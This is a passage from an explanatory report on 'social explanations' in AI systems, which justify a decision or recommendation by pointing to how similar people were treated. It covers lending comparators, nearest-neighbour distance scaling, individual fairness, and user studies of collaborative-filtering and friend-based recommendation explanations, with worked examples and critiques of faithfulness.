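# Social explanations in AI systems: showing users how others with similar inputs were treated

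## What a social explanation is and how similar people are found

A social explanation explains what an AI system did in one person's case by describing what other people chose, what happened to them, or what the system decided about them. Social explanations are part of explainable AI, a field of research that tries to make the outputs of automated systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. A bookshop's website gives a social explanation when it tells a customer that it recommended a novel because readers with similar tastes rated it highly. A bank gives one when it tells a rejected applicant how it treated other people with similar income and debts.

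*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an invented applicant whom a bank turns down. The applicant has a credit score of 580, an annual income of $28,000 and six years in work. The paper uses a language model to word the explanation in different ways. One version lists how much each factor affected the result. Credit score lowered it by 0.35, income by 0.25 and existing debt by 0.15, while length of employment raised it by 0.10. Another version tells the applicant that the bank also turned down similar applicants in the past, and describes a typical one with a credit score of 550, an income of $25,000 and five years in work. This version is social because it compares the applicant with other people, which the list of factors does not do.

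The same applicant also learns that a score of 600 and an income of $40,000 would probably have brought approval. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in a person's own inputs would have changed the outcome, without referring to other people. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the format for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, someone with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan.

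Social and counterfactual explanations can overlap. *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (2025) describes a program that shows a refused applicant how to succeed by pointing to "applicant3", the closest person with the opposite result. This serves the purpose of a counterfactual by presenting another person's case, which makes it a social explanation too. If applicant3 is a real person, their combination of income and debt certainly exists, which is an advantage over a computed counterfactual. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a framework for designing explanations for lay people, still lists similar examples and counterfactual examples as separate forms.

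From here on, "decision subject" means the person a system decides about, and "comparator" means another person whose treatment the explanation shows alongside the decision subject's.

Information about comparators comes in three forms. The bank may describe single cases, such as a person with an income of 41,000 and debts of 14,000 who got the loan. Researchers call this a case-based explanation, which *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) defines by its use of actual prior cases. The typical refused applicant in Bello and colleagues' example does not meet that definition, because their model generates the profile to represent refused applicants in general, and perhaps nobody ever applied with those figures. The bank may instead give a proportion, for instance that it refused 6 of 10 similar applicants. Or it may give a position in a distribution, such as a score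 higher than those of 30 percent of borrowers.

A single case lets the reader compare line by line, but someone chose that case, and a different one might suggest the opposite conclusion. It also reveals the most about a real person. A proportion is harder to cherry-pick, but a figure such as 6 refusals among 10 similar applicants is hard to interpret without knowing how the bank chose the ten. The same bank might have refused only 30 of the nearest 100. A position ranks the applicant against everyone, so the bank doesn't have to judge who is similar, but the reader doesn't learn how similar people were treated.

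### Other meanings of the term

Researchers use "social explanation" in different ways. In work on recommender systems, it usually means an explanation that mentions the user's friends, such as "X, Y and 2 friends like this", an example from Sharma and Cosley's *Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013). Zhang and Chen's *Explainable Recommendation* (2018) puts explanations based on similar strangers under a different heading, because users know nothing about these strangers and may doubt them, and because showing them raises privacy concerns. A more recent survey, *Display Content, Display Methods and Evaluation Methods of the HCI* (2025), reports one classification with a "human style", based on similar users, and another with a "social" category. Bello and colleagues use "social explainability" to mean plain-language answers that the general public can follow.

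*Social Explainability of AI*, a study by Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues led from Coventry University, uses the term in the sense furthest from all of these. It starts from the sociologist Anthony Giddens's observation that people board aircraft without understanding them because they trust the institutions behind them. After discussion sessions with 24 people, the team showed 350 people in the UK online advertisements, each with an explanation. The technical explanation gave percentage weights for factors such as search history and time of day. The "social" explanations stated that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had certified the system, that the company valued users' privacy and would not pass on their data, or that it would store their data for only 24 hours.

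Average trust was 2.32 on a scale from 0 to 5. People who rated their digital skills lowest trusted the system least after a purely technical explanation, while technical detail raised trust in the most skilled group. Explanations that combined a reassurance with a line about the person's past searches raised trust more than reassurance alone, even though the researchers did not tailor the advertisements to the participants. A sentence telling someone that an ad appeared because of an earlier search for carpentry tools was therefore true only by coincidence.

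In this report, a social explanation is one that refers to the outcomes, choices or experiences of other people, whether friends or strangers. Certificates, privacy promises and plain language are not social explanations, because none of them refers to another customer.

### Nearest neighbours and the choice of scale

To find similar applicants, a computer needs a similarity measure, a rule that turns two people's inputs into one number for how far apart they are. A common starting point is straight-line, or Euclidean, distance. Take the difference on each input, square it, add up the squares and take the square root:

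distance(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …]

The program calculates this distance from the decision subject to each person in the records and keeps the closest few, called the nearest neighbours.

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 10, both in thousands. The bank has records of two earlier applicants, A and B.

| | Income | Debt | Bank's decision | Distance on raw numbers | Distance after scaling |
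|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 14 | Approval | 4.1 | 1.00 |
| B | 46 | 10.5 | Refusal | 6.0 | 0.33 |

Applicant A is nearer when distance is calculated from the raw numbers, at √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.1, compared with √(6² + 0.5²) ≈ 6.0 for B. The explanation therefore shows the applicant that the bank approved the most similar person on file, which gives the applicant a reason to complain.

But with raw numbers, a difference of a thousand in income counts as much as a thousand in debt, even if incomes vary far more from person to person. The usual remedy is to divide each difference by the standard deviation of that input, which measures how widely values spread around the average. With standard deviations of 20 for income and 4 for debt, A's gaps become 0.05 and 1, and B's become 0.3 and 0.125. B is now nearer, at a distance of 0.33 compared with 1.00 for A. This reverses the explanation,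 because the bank refused B too and its decision now looks consistent.

The applicant, A, B and the bank's decisions are all unchanged. With these figures, B becomes the nearer neighbour once the standard deviation of income is about one and a half times that of debt. Both standard deviations depend on who else is in the records. If the bank took on enough heavily indebted customers to raise the standard deviation of debt from 4 to 14, and that of income stayed the same, A would be the nearest neighbour again.

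Scaling by the standard deviation fixes the problem of units but does not make the measure neutral. The standard deviation reflects how common a gap is among customers, not how much that gap matters for repaying a loan.

Counterfactuals have the same weakness, because finding the smallest sufficient change also requires measuring distance. Wachter and colleagues demonstrated this on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They asked what would have to be different for each student to get an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, raw distances produced an answer with an exam score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, which is far off the scale. When they normalised each input by its standard deviation, the answer was an exam score of 34.1 and a grade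 average of 2.9. They recommend, as a first choice, adding up the absolute differences, each divided by the input's median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the middle value), which a few extreme values hardly affect. They expect designers to refine that choice for each subject and task.

Someone therefore has to choose the criteria for similarity. Microsoft's design guidance on explanation by similar examples advises designers to do this with a machine learning practitioner and warns against criteria that mean nothing to users. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) points out that when there are many features, the neighbours themselves may be too complex for a person to interpret. An applicant can check two numbers against A's and B's, but with forty numbers has to trust that the cases are similar.

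### What the neighbours' outcomes mean

Designers also have to decide which facts about the neighbours to show. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people, most of whom had help from an AI, to accept or reject loan requests. One group saw the three nearest neighbours of each request, found by Euclidean distance on standardised inputs. The group saw the AI's prediction for each neighbour, although the dataset also holds the real answer to every request. In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) illustrate the other option with a program that predicts the price of a house and supports the figure with the actual prices of similar houses.

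The model's decisions for the neighbours are evidence of whether it is consistent, though a model can be consistently wrong. Later outcomes, such as whether the neighbours repaid, help users judge whether the decision was sensible. In lending, a bank doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid its loan, so a statement like "8 of 10 similar borrowers repaid" describes only the people it accepted. They may have been better risks in ways that the recorded inputs miss.

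A reader in a hurry may not notice which kind of fact is on the screen. Cau and Spano expected people to find studying neighbours tiring and to simply follow the majority.

### When neighbours are the reason for a decision

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Asking people whether an explanation seems right measures plausibility, so a survey of satisfied applicants could not establish faithfulness. A more recent thesis, *Enhancing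 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, since the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the past cases closest to a new one and assigns the majority outcome. Showing users those cases therefore shows them what produced the output, provided that the explanation uses the same cases and the same similarity measure. The model in Bello and colleagues' example works roughly like this, but it first compresses each application into a representation learned from the data and measures distance between those representations. The applicant sees a credit score and an income, but not the numbers used to measure similarity.

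Most other models, such as neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote), learn from past applicants during training and then apply what they learned to each new applicant, without looking up similar people. Any neighbours shown to the user are an illustration added afterwards. Cau and Spano, whose AI was a random forest, acknowledge that examples do not usually give direct insight into how a model works. In the case of A and B, changing the scale replaces an approved neighbour with a refused one while the bank's model stays the same, so the difference between the two explanations cannot have come from the model.

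A partial fix is what Keane and Kenny call a twin system. Engineers measure how heavily the neural network relies on each input and use those measurements as weights in the neighbour search. A South Korean group, for example, set one input at a time to zero across the training data and recorded how much the network's predictions changed. Inputs that changed the predictions more counted for more in the distance between cases. Neighbours found this way are at least similar in the inputs that affect the network's predictions.

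How well a twin system works depends on how well a list of weights can summarise a network, and Keane and Kenny still class the result as an after-the-fact rationale for the output. They found only 21 distinct twin systems after checking 1,102 search results. Jacovi and Goldberg think that faithfulness comes in degrees and that a perfectly faithful explanation will probably never be found. On that view, a twin system seems a reasonable goal, since it is more faithful than neighbours picked by standard deviation, though less faithful than a model that actually decides by neighbours.

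### Individual fairness

A refused applicant who hears about A will probably feel that people in similar positions should get similar answers. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned that intuition into a formal requirement, now known as individual fairness. For every pair of people x and y, a system M must satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) is the set of probabilities with which the system gives person x each possible outcome, D measures how far apart two such sets are, and d measures how different two people are for the task at hand. With one standard choice of D, both scales run from 0 to 1. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and the bank approves one with probability 0.9, it must approve the other with probability at least 0.8.

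A bank with a hard cutoff is certain to approve the person just above the line and refuse the person just below it, so D equals 1. That breaks the condition unless the two count as completely unlike under d. A bank can comply by letting the chance of approval fall gradually, but then two nearly identical applicants will sometimes get opposite answers without any breach. One approved comparator is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove a breach. Meeting the condition also doesn't show that the treatment is any good. Dwork and colleagues observe that a system that gives everyone the same probabilities always satisfies it, so a bank that refused everybody would pass.

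Which people count as similar depends on d. Dwork and colleagues want d to be public and open to continual refinement, and they expect that it would typically be imposed by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation. They do not leave it to the company making the decisions, because their framework does not assume that the company can be trusted. They acknowledge that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available is among the hardest parts of their proposal.

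Later work has not made similarity much easier to define. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) leaves the definition to policymakers and notes that what counts as similar in one context may not count in another. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions an alternative in which a human arbiter helps to supply the measure. According to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), the distance measure d will in many realistic settings not be a simple function of the features that the model sees. This is a problem for nearest neighbours, which a program can compute only from recorded data. Dwork and colleagues give the example of college admissions offices, some of which add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students and so treat two people with different raw scores as similar.

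The distance used to pick comparators for an explanation is usually a standard formula with standard scaling, and rarely a d of this kind. If the lender chooses the distance, it also chooses the people an applicant can judge the decision against.

### Why people want comparators

One reason to show users similar cases is to let them check consistency. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) hold that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases got different decisions (or two different-looking cases got the same one). A list of factors answers the first question and a counterfactual answers the second, but people can ask the third only after seeing another case. Their example is a bank that properly considers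 income but relies on it to different degrees in apparently similar applications, which undermines trust in the process.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues also point out that explanations take time and effort, and that society tends to demand one only when there is reason to suspect an error. Different decisions for two apparently identical people are such a reason, since the decision may have depended on something irrelevant or on chance. A comparator can therefore give an applicant grounds to ask for an explanation.

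The other reason is to obtain evidence of unfairness. Leben (2023), in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, argues that people who suffer an adverse decision should care about an explanation to the extent that it is evidence of whether the decision was fair. In US discrimination cases, a plaintiff often points to a comparator, a "similarly situated" person who does not share the plaintiff's protected characteristic, such as race or sex, and who was treated better. Leben quotes a federal appeals court that in 2019 was still asking how similar the two people must be, which is the legal version of the problem of choosing d.

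Leben argues that the best evidence is counterfactual rather than a comparison with other people, because the ideally similar person is the same person with one small thing changed. The evidence should show that a change within the applicant's control, such as paying off $2,000 of debt, would have led to approval, and that changing something irrelevant, such as gender, would have made no difference. Critics object that race can't simply be changed while the rest of a person stays fixed. Leben concedes this but replies that the test can vary the features that most closely predict race.

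The argument is good on its own terms, because a counterfactual answers the quibble that A and B differ in some further respect. But to get a counterfactual, the applicant depends on whoever can run the model, normally the lender, whereas two applicants can compare their letters without anyone's permission. Leben does not think, however, that wanting such information creates a right to it. He writes that job applicants have an interest in knowing what other employees earn but are not entitled to be told, and that a company with a competing interest may withhold the figures.

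## Film and book recommendations explained by other users' ratings

Many film and book recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts how much someone will like an item from the ratings other people gave it. Because the prediction is calculated from other people's ratings, it can easily be explained by showing them to the user. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described an early version for Usenet, a network of public discussion groups. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5, and a server predicted their scores for articles they had not yet read, assuming that people who agreed in the past would probably agree again.

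GroupLens did not tell readers whose opinions a prediction was based on, and people could enter ratings under a pseudonym. But the servers shared ratings by posting them in a newsgroup. Each line gave the rater's pseudonym, the article, the score and sometimes how many seconds the person spent reading. These were pseudonymised data, meaning that codes replaced names but someone with extra information could still link the records to a person. Anyone with access to the newsgroup could have collected all the ratings under one pseudonym.

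### From ratings to a prediction

The program first measures how far each of the other users agrees with the person it is advising. The usual similarity measure is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite tastes to +1 for matching ones:

s(u, v) = Σ (r(u,i) − r̄(u)) (r(v,i) − r̄(v)) / √[ Σ (r(u,i) − r̄(u))² × Σ (r(v,i) − r̄(v))² ]

Here r(u,i) is user u's rating of item i, r̄(u) is u's average rating, and the sums run over the items that both users have rated. The prediction starts from the person's own average and adds a weighted average of how far each neighbour's rating of the new item lies above or below that neighbour's average:

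p(u, i) = r̄(u) + Σ s(u,v) (r(v,i) − r̄(v)) / Σ |s(u,v)|

The sums in this formula run over the neighbours v. *Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Ekstrand, Riedl and Konstan, 2010) explains that subtracting the averages corrects for some people giving higher ratings than others.

Suppose Ines has rated four films. Three other users have rated the same four films and also a new one that she hasn't seen.

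| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 | Average of the four | Correlation with Ines | New film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.90 | 5 |
| Carla | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Dan | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | −0.60 | 1 |

Ines's ratings differ from her average by +2, +1, −1 and −2, and Ben's differ from his by +1, +2, −1 and −2. Multiplying the pairs and adding them up gives 9. The bottom of the formula is √(10 × 10) = 10, so their correlation is 0.90. On the new film, Ben is 2 above his average, Carla is exactly at hers and Dan is 2 below his. The prediction for Ines is therefore

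3 + [0.90 × 2 + 0.67 × 0 + (−0.60) × (−2)] / (0.90 + 0.67 + 0.60) = 3 + 3.0 / 2.17 ≈ 4.4

Carla's four lowers the prediction because she gives four stars on average. Without her, it would be 5.0. Dan tends to dislike what Ines likes, so his one raises the prediction, which would drop to about 4.1 without him. A chart of these neighbours' ratings would show Ines only a five, a four and a one, and she would probably mistake the four for support and the one for a warning.

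Many systems keep only the most similar users, which would normally exclude Dan. Ekstrand and colleagues' worked example includes such a neighbour, with a correlation of −0.515, because only two other users had rated the film. Carla's case is more typical. The neighbours' ratings produce the output here, so showing them is about as faithful as a social explanation gets, but a plain chart of those ratings still omits the averages and weights that the program used. Such a chart would have suited Ringo, an early music recommender, better because, according to Ekstrand and colleagues, it averaged the neighbours' ratings without weighting them.

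Four shared films are also too few to establish that two people have similar tastes. If two users have rated n of the same items and n is below 50, one correction multiplies their correlation by n/50. This would cut Ben's correlation from 0.90 to 0.07. If Carla and Dan had 50 films in common with Ines and the same correlations as before, Ben's rating would hardly affect the prediction, which would fall to about 4.0. Ekstrand and colleagues suggest starting with 20 to 50 neighbours in many domains, because users with low correlations add more noise than information.

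### Which explanations made people want to see a film

Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000), in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, tested explanations on users of MovieLens, a film recommendation website run by their research group at the University of Minnesota. In the first experiment, 78 users looked at 21 explanations of the same film recommendation. For each explanation, they rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to go and see the film.

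| Explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Histogram of neighbours' ratings, grouped into good, neutral and bad | 5.25 |
| How often MovieLens had been right for this user before | 5.19 |
| Histogram of neighbours' ratings, one bar per star rating | 5.09 |
| No supporting data (two versions) | about 4.5 |
| Graph of neighbours' ratings and similarity together | 4.36 |
| Rating and percentage agreement of the closest neighbour | 4.21 |
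| Number of neighbours and their average correlation | 4.08 |
| Average rating among all users | 3.94 |

The grouped histogram ranked first, and several explanations did worse than giving no data. The failure of the similarity displays is striking because similarity makes the recommendation personal. Herlocker and colleagues attributed the poor results to statistics and graphs that confused users. Few filmgoers know whether a correlation of 0.4 is high, and someone who reads it as 40 percent agreement will think the neighbours are a poor match. The average correlation also leaves out what the neighbours thought of the film, which is what a filmgoer wants to know.

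The second-placed explanation was a statement of how accurate MovieLens had been for the user in the past. It was almost as persuasive as the best histogram, though it didn't mention other people. So the histogram's success doesn't show that people particularly want to hear about similar users. They may respond to any simple sign that the prediction is reliable.

The survey *Display Content, Display Methods and Evaluation Methods of the HCI* attributes higher user satisfaction to the histogram, but the first experiment measured how much people wanted to see the film. Because every participant judged a single film, the experiment could not show whether any of the explanations helped people tell films they would enjoy from films they wouldn't.

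The second experiment gave explanations to users of the live MovieLens website and asked them about the films they went on to watch. Among 210 users, no group made significantly better choices than the others. Even so, 86% of those who answered the exit survey wanted the site to add the explanations, though people who disliked or ignored the feature may have been less likely to answer.

### When the chart misleads

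Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, distinguished between using an explanation to promote an item, by persuading people to try it, and using it to help them judge accurately how much they will like it. A shop may care mostly about promotion, though accuracy may matter more to it if customers start returning their purchases.

The study used a book recommender called LIBRA, with 34 people and 53 recommendations. Participants first saw an explanation without the book's title or author and estimated, on a 5-point scale, how they would rate the book. They then read about the book on Amazon and rated it again. If an explanation helps people judge a book accurately, the two ratings should be close.

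With the neighbour histogram, the first rating averaged 4.49 and the second 3.75, an overestimate of 0.74 points. The correlation between the two was −0.02, so the first rating was almost no help in predicting the second. Two other explanations of the same books did better. One listed keywords from the book's description, and the other listed the reader's own earlier ratings that had most influenced the recommendation. Neither produced an overestimate on average, and the correlations between the first and second ratings were 0.34 and 0.43 respectively.

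The histogram failed because a recommender chooses books that the neighbours liked, so nearly every chart a reader sees has tall bars on the favourable side. Suppose 1,000 books are equally good, each neighbour has a 60 percent chance of liking any of them, and ten neighbours have rated each one. By luck alone, nine or ten neighbours will like about 46 of the books. A recommender that picks the top-rated books will offer those 46, each with a nearly unanimous chart. A reader with the same tastes as the neighbours still has only a 60 percent chance of liking each one.

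Approval from neighbours is some evidence that a book is good, and the recommender has already used it to pick the books. The reader now has to choose among the recommended books, and charts that all look alike don't help. It would be more useful to know how this reader rated earlier books that came with similar charts. The neighbours are also strangers, so the reader can't allow for someone's odd taste in thrillers, as they could with a friend.

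Selection also affects the ratings before they reach the chart. Resnick and colleagues noticed that if the first few readers rate an article too highly, others will read it and correct the score, but if the first ratings are too low, people who would have enjoyed the article may never open it. They also noticed that ratings from people who follow a recommender's predictions are a biased sample, and planned to have participants in their next test read and rate every article in a common set.

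Bilgic and Mooney's sample was small. With 53 pairs of ratings, the correlation of −0.02 has a 95% range of about −0.29 to 0.25, and the real uncertainty is larger because some people contributed more than one pair. This range overlaps with the one for the keyword explanation. The correlation was also bound to be weak because most of the first ratings were near the top of the scale. The evidence for the overestimate is stronger, because an average error of 0.74 points across 53 cases is unlikely to be due to chance.

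Participants also gave the second rating after reading the book's Amazon page, not the book itself, so they were responding partly to the publisher's promotional description and other customers' reviews. The histogram misled them by more than 0.74 points if the page made the books look better than they were, and by less if people enjoy books more than they expect to from a web page.

Together, the two studies suggest that the chart makes people more willing to try an item without making them better at choosing. The chart reveals little about the neighbours because it shows only totals and no names, although someone who tracks changes in published totals can sometimes work out what one person chose.

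### Neighbours found after the recommendation

Many newer recommenders predict ratings without looking up neighbours. Matrix factorisation, for example, gives every user and every item a short list of numbers called latent factors, which work roughly like topics. One number might reflect how much a user likes dark comedies, and the matching number how much of a dark comedy a film is. To predict a rating, the system multiplies the user's number for each topic by the film's and adds up the results. The system calculates these numbers in training from everyone's ratings, so a line such as "several users who are similar to you liked this item" is an illustration added afterwards, as it is with a neural network.

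*Explaining Latent Factor Models for Recommendation with Influence Functions* (2018) uses a technique from statistics to estimate how individual ratings in the training data affect a prediction. The most influential ratings then serve as a neighbour-style explanation.

Salmeron and Arévalo (2026), in *Spectral Biclustering-Driven Scalability for Post-Hoc Explainability in Recommender Systems*, test influence more directly by deleting data and retraining the model. Removing one user at a time would take too many training runs, so their method sorts users and items into blocks and removes a whole block of ratings each time. On film ratings from MovieLens and data from Amazon, removing particular blocks often affected recommendations at the top of the list more than those lower down. Some blocks had been making the recommendations worse. The method can show that a recommendation depended on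 a certain group of users, but the result depends on how the researchers draw the blocks.

A method from Johnson and Cohen (2026), in *xLightGCN*, attaches a figure to how much the explanation leaves out. It works on a family of recommenders that treat users and items as points in a network, with a link wherever a user has chosen an item. Each point starts with a list of numbers, and the model repeatedly mixes in the numbers of linked points before multiplying the user's final list by the item's to get a score. All the mixing is simple weighted addition, so the method can calculate exactly how much each starting point contributed. It keeps the largest contributors on the user's side and on the item's side, recomputes the score from those alone, and compares the two scores:

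fidelity = 1 − |full score − score from the selected points| / |full score|

Johnson and Cohen's example comes from Gowalla, a dataset of places people visited. The 15 largest contributors on each side reproduced 1.3250 of the full score of 1.9147, a fidelity of 0.69. Showing more points raises fidelity but soon makes the picture too crowded to read. In tests on 100 random pairs of users and places, each additional point raised fidelity less than the ones before.

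That improves on a chart with no indication of what is missing, but the figure covers only the last stage of the process, because the starting numbers themselves come from training on everyone's visits. The people who influenced a score most can also include some whose tastes are unlike the user's, as Dan's were unlike Ines's, so "people like you enjoyed this" could be false even when the list of influential people is right. The method marks contributors that lowered the score as well as those that raised it, so it is less one-sided than the usual histogram. Johnson and Cohen intend it for developers and auditors and have not tested it on users.

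Recommenders that use language models can bring neighbours back into the process. *Do LLMs Understand Collaborative Signals?* (2025) finds the users whose ratings are most similar to a person's and includes those users' ratings in the model's prompt. *Internalizing Multi-Agent Reasoning for Accurate and Efficient LLM-based Recommendation* (2026) has a tool that finds other users who interacted with the items in a person's history and summarises those users' preferences in a sentence, such as a liking for "hard science fiction with complex world-building". The neighbours are at least an input here, but a language model doesn't apply a fixed formula to its input, so their presence in the prompt doesn't establish how much they influenced the recommendation.

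Other systems use a language model to word the explanation. *G-Refer* (2025) retrieves evidence about users and items from a network of past choices, filters out the less relevant parts and trains a language model to write explanations from the rest. This ties the text to real records, but those records may not be what produced the recommendation. *FIRE* (2025) finds that generated explanations often offer vague sentiment or generic praise and fail to reflect the recommendation model's reasoning. It attributes this partly to training on customer reviews, which describe people's experiences of a product, not why a system recommended it.

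An explanation can mention other users even when the evidence behind it is about something else. *Bridging Collaborative Filtering and Large Language Models with Dynamic Alignment, Multimodal Fusion* (2025) gives an example in which the system recommends *The Martian* because the person's recent science fiction viewing resembles that of "users who also watched it". But the formula that gathers the evidence selects items close to *The Martian*, not people close to the viewer. Other people's viewing may well have determined which items count as close, so the explanation has some basis, but the system has not compared this viewer with any particular person. The method also includes a training penalty for cases where removing the evidence makes no difference, but the printed formula seems to do the reverse, because the penalty grows once the evidence raises accuracy by more than 0.05.

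Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations on real users in *From latent factors to language*. Their recommender uses an interpretable form of matrix factorisation. It describes each person as a mixture of five "user types", each with a predicted rating for each of 100 films. The person's predicted rating for a film is the average of the types' ratings, weighted by the mixture. A language model gave the types names such as the Thought Provoker, who likes *Parasite* and *Fight Club*. The types are composites of many users' tastes, so they could have supplied a faithful social explanation, such as "people with your mix of tastes tend to rate this film highly", without exposing any individual.

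The researchers instructed the language model not to mention the weighting of user types, so participants saw short pitches instead, such as one praising *Jurassic Park* for its epic action and its reflections on human ambition. A second set of explanations compared the recommended film with films the participant had liked, and a third combined the two approaches. A fourth group of participants got no explanation.

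The 326 participants each judged three recommendations. The explanations made no significant difference to how they rated the films. Participants found comparisons with their own favourites more transparent than explanations drawn from the model, although the model does not directly use a person's favourites when it recommends a new film. The difference was small, but it counts against the idea that users can recognise a faithful explanation. Participants were rating plausibility, and films they already knew made an explanation more plausible. Manderlier and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the films again after learning more about them, so the study leaves open whether any of the explanations improved people's judgment, which Bilgic and Mooney had tried to find out twenty years earlier.

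## Recommendations explained by naming friends

Friends are easier to judge than the anonymous neighbours in a ratings chart, because most people know which of their friends share their taste in music. Sharma and Cosley cite earlier research in which people preferred explanations based on friends they knew to explanations based on neighbours found by a computer. Social networks could easily supply such explanations because they already had records of who was friends with whom. Facebook users press a Like button on pages for bands, shops and films, and by 2013 the site was showing the names of friends who had liked a page and how many there were.

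Naming friends also leaves the user to judge whether those people share their tastes. A collaborative filter calculates whose tastes match the user's, but an explanation such as "7 of your friends like this" is based on whom the user knows.

### An experiment with unfamiliar music

Sharma and Cosley built a web application called ExploreMusic and recruited 237 people at a university, with an average age of 20.5. The application collected the musical artists each participant's Facebook friends had liked, and the participant picked at least 30 they didn't know. They then saw each artist's name and picture with one of five randomly assigned explanations, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to check the artist out.

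Two of the explanations named a close friend. To identify close friends, the program counted the likes, comments and wall posts each friend had exchanged with the participant in the participant's last 500 interactions. It skipped any artist that no close friend had liked.

At least three days later, 175 of the participants listened to three songs each by some of the artists, chosen at random. They rated how much they liked each artist on a scale from 0 to 10, without seeing the explanations again.

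| Explanation | Average willingness to try | Willingness ratings above 5 | Average liking after listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of Facebook users who like the artist | 2.36 | 17.5% | 4.86 |
| Number of friends who like the artist | 2.12 | 13.7% | 4.14 |
| Name of a random friend | 2.08 | 14.1% | 4.57 |
| Name of a close friend | 2.52 | 20.0% | 4.57 |
| Name of a close friend and number of friends | 2.71 | 23.9% | 4.63 |

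Artists were rated significantly higher when the explanation combined a close friend's name with a count of friends than when it gave a random friend's name or a count alone. The effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and most artists were rated below 2 whatever the explanation. Some of the advantage may come from the artists, since only those that a close friend had liked could appear with a close friend's name. But those artists were not rated notably higher once people had heard them.

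A friend's name could also put people off. One participant immediately ruled out artists liked by friends whose taste in music seemed different. Another was sure they would not look up a rapper because the friend named was a younger boy from high school "who thinks he is cool". The averages therefore combine positive and negative reactions, and the names may have mattered more to individual decisions than the 0.6-point difference suggests.

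Willingness to try an artist only weakly predicted how much people liked the music. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.17, so willingness accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in liking. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how much people liked the artists after listening. As with the neighbour histogram, a more persuasive explanation did not help people choose better. The random choice of artists strengthens this result, because participants also heard artists they would have skipped. But every artist came with some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people would have predicted their own liking better or worse from the name and picture alone.

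### A model of how explanations shift ratings

Sharma and Cosley describe the willingness ratings as a mixture of two curves:

h(x) = a × αe^(−αx) + (1 − a) × N(x; μ, σ)

Here h(x) is how common a rating of x is. The first curve represents people's own inclination, which for an unknown artist is usually to say no, so it is highest at 0 and falls steeply. A larger α means a pickier person. The second curve represents the effect of the explanation, and is a bell curve with centre μ and spread σ. The weight a, which the paper calls rigidness, sets how much the first curve counts.

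When the explanation gave only the number of friends, the best fit was a = 0.74, implying that about 26 percent of ratings came from the explanation curve. When it gave a close friend's name and a count, the best fit was a = 0.61 with a bell curve centred on 6.84, implying that about 39 percent did.

Sharma and Cosley also used a standard clustering algorithm to sort participants into three groups by the average and variance of their ratings, and fitted the model to each group. The 89 people in the lowest group gave an average rating of 0.67 and had a weight a of 0.62. The 64 people in the highest group gave an average rating of 4.89 and had a weight a of only 0.08, which Sharma and Cosley take as a sign that these people relied heavily on explanations. That reading is doubtful, because someone curious about all new music would also give many ratings around 5 and land in the same group, even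 if they ignored the explanations. Telling the two kinds of people apart would require ratings of artists shown without explanations.

The published figures also don't quite agree. The model's average, a/α + (1 − a)μ, should equal the average of the real ratings. With the values for all explanations combined (a = 0.69, α = 0.47, μ = 6.88), it comes to about 3.6, but participants' average rating was about 2.3. The model is more useful for describing the two humps in the ratings than for measuring how much an explanation influences people.

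### Explaining a choice made for a group of friends

Friends also appear in explanations when a system chooses something for all of them at once, such as a restaurant. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and two co-authors, 2025) tested whether explanations help people understand such choices. Its 271 participants saw invented groups of five friends who had each rated ten restaurants from 1 to 5. Four of the friends had similar tastes, and the fifth had different ones.

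Each participant saw recommendations made by one of three rules. The additive rule picks the restaurant with the highest total rating. "Least misery" picks the one whose lowest rating is highest, and approval voting picks the one with the most ratings above 3. Suppose the friends rate one restaurant 5, 5, 4, 4 and 1, and all of them rate another 3. The additive rule and approval voting choose the first restaurant, but least misery chooses the second because one friend gave the first a 1.

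A third of the participants got no explanation, a third got a one-sentence explanation, and a third got the sentence with a bar chart of everyone's ratings. After six practice rounds, they answered six questions in which they had to predict a recommendation, say what would change it, or spot a wrong one.

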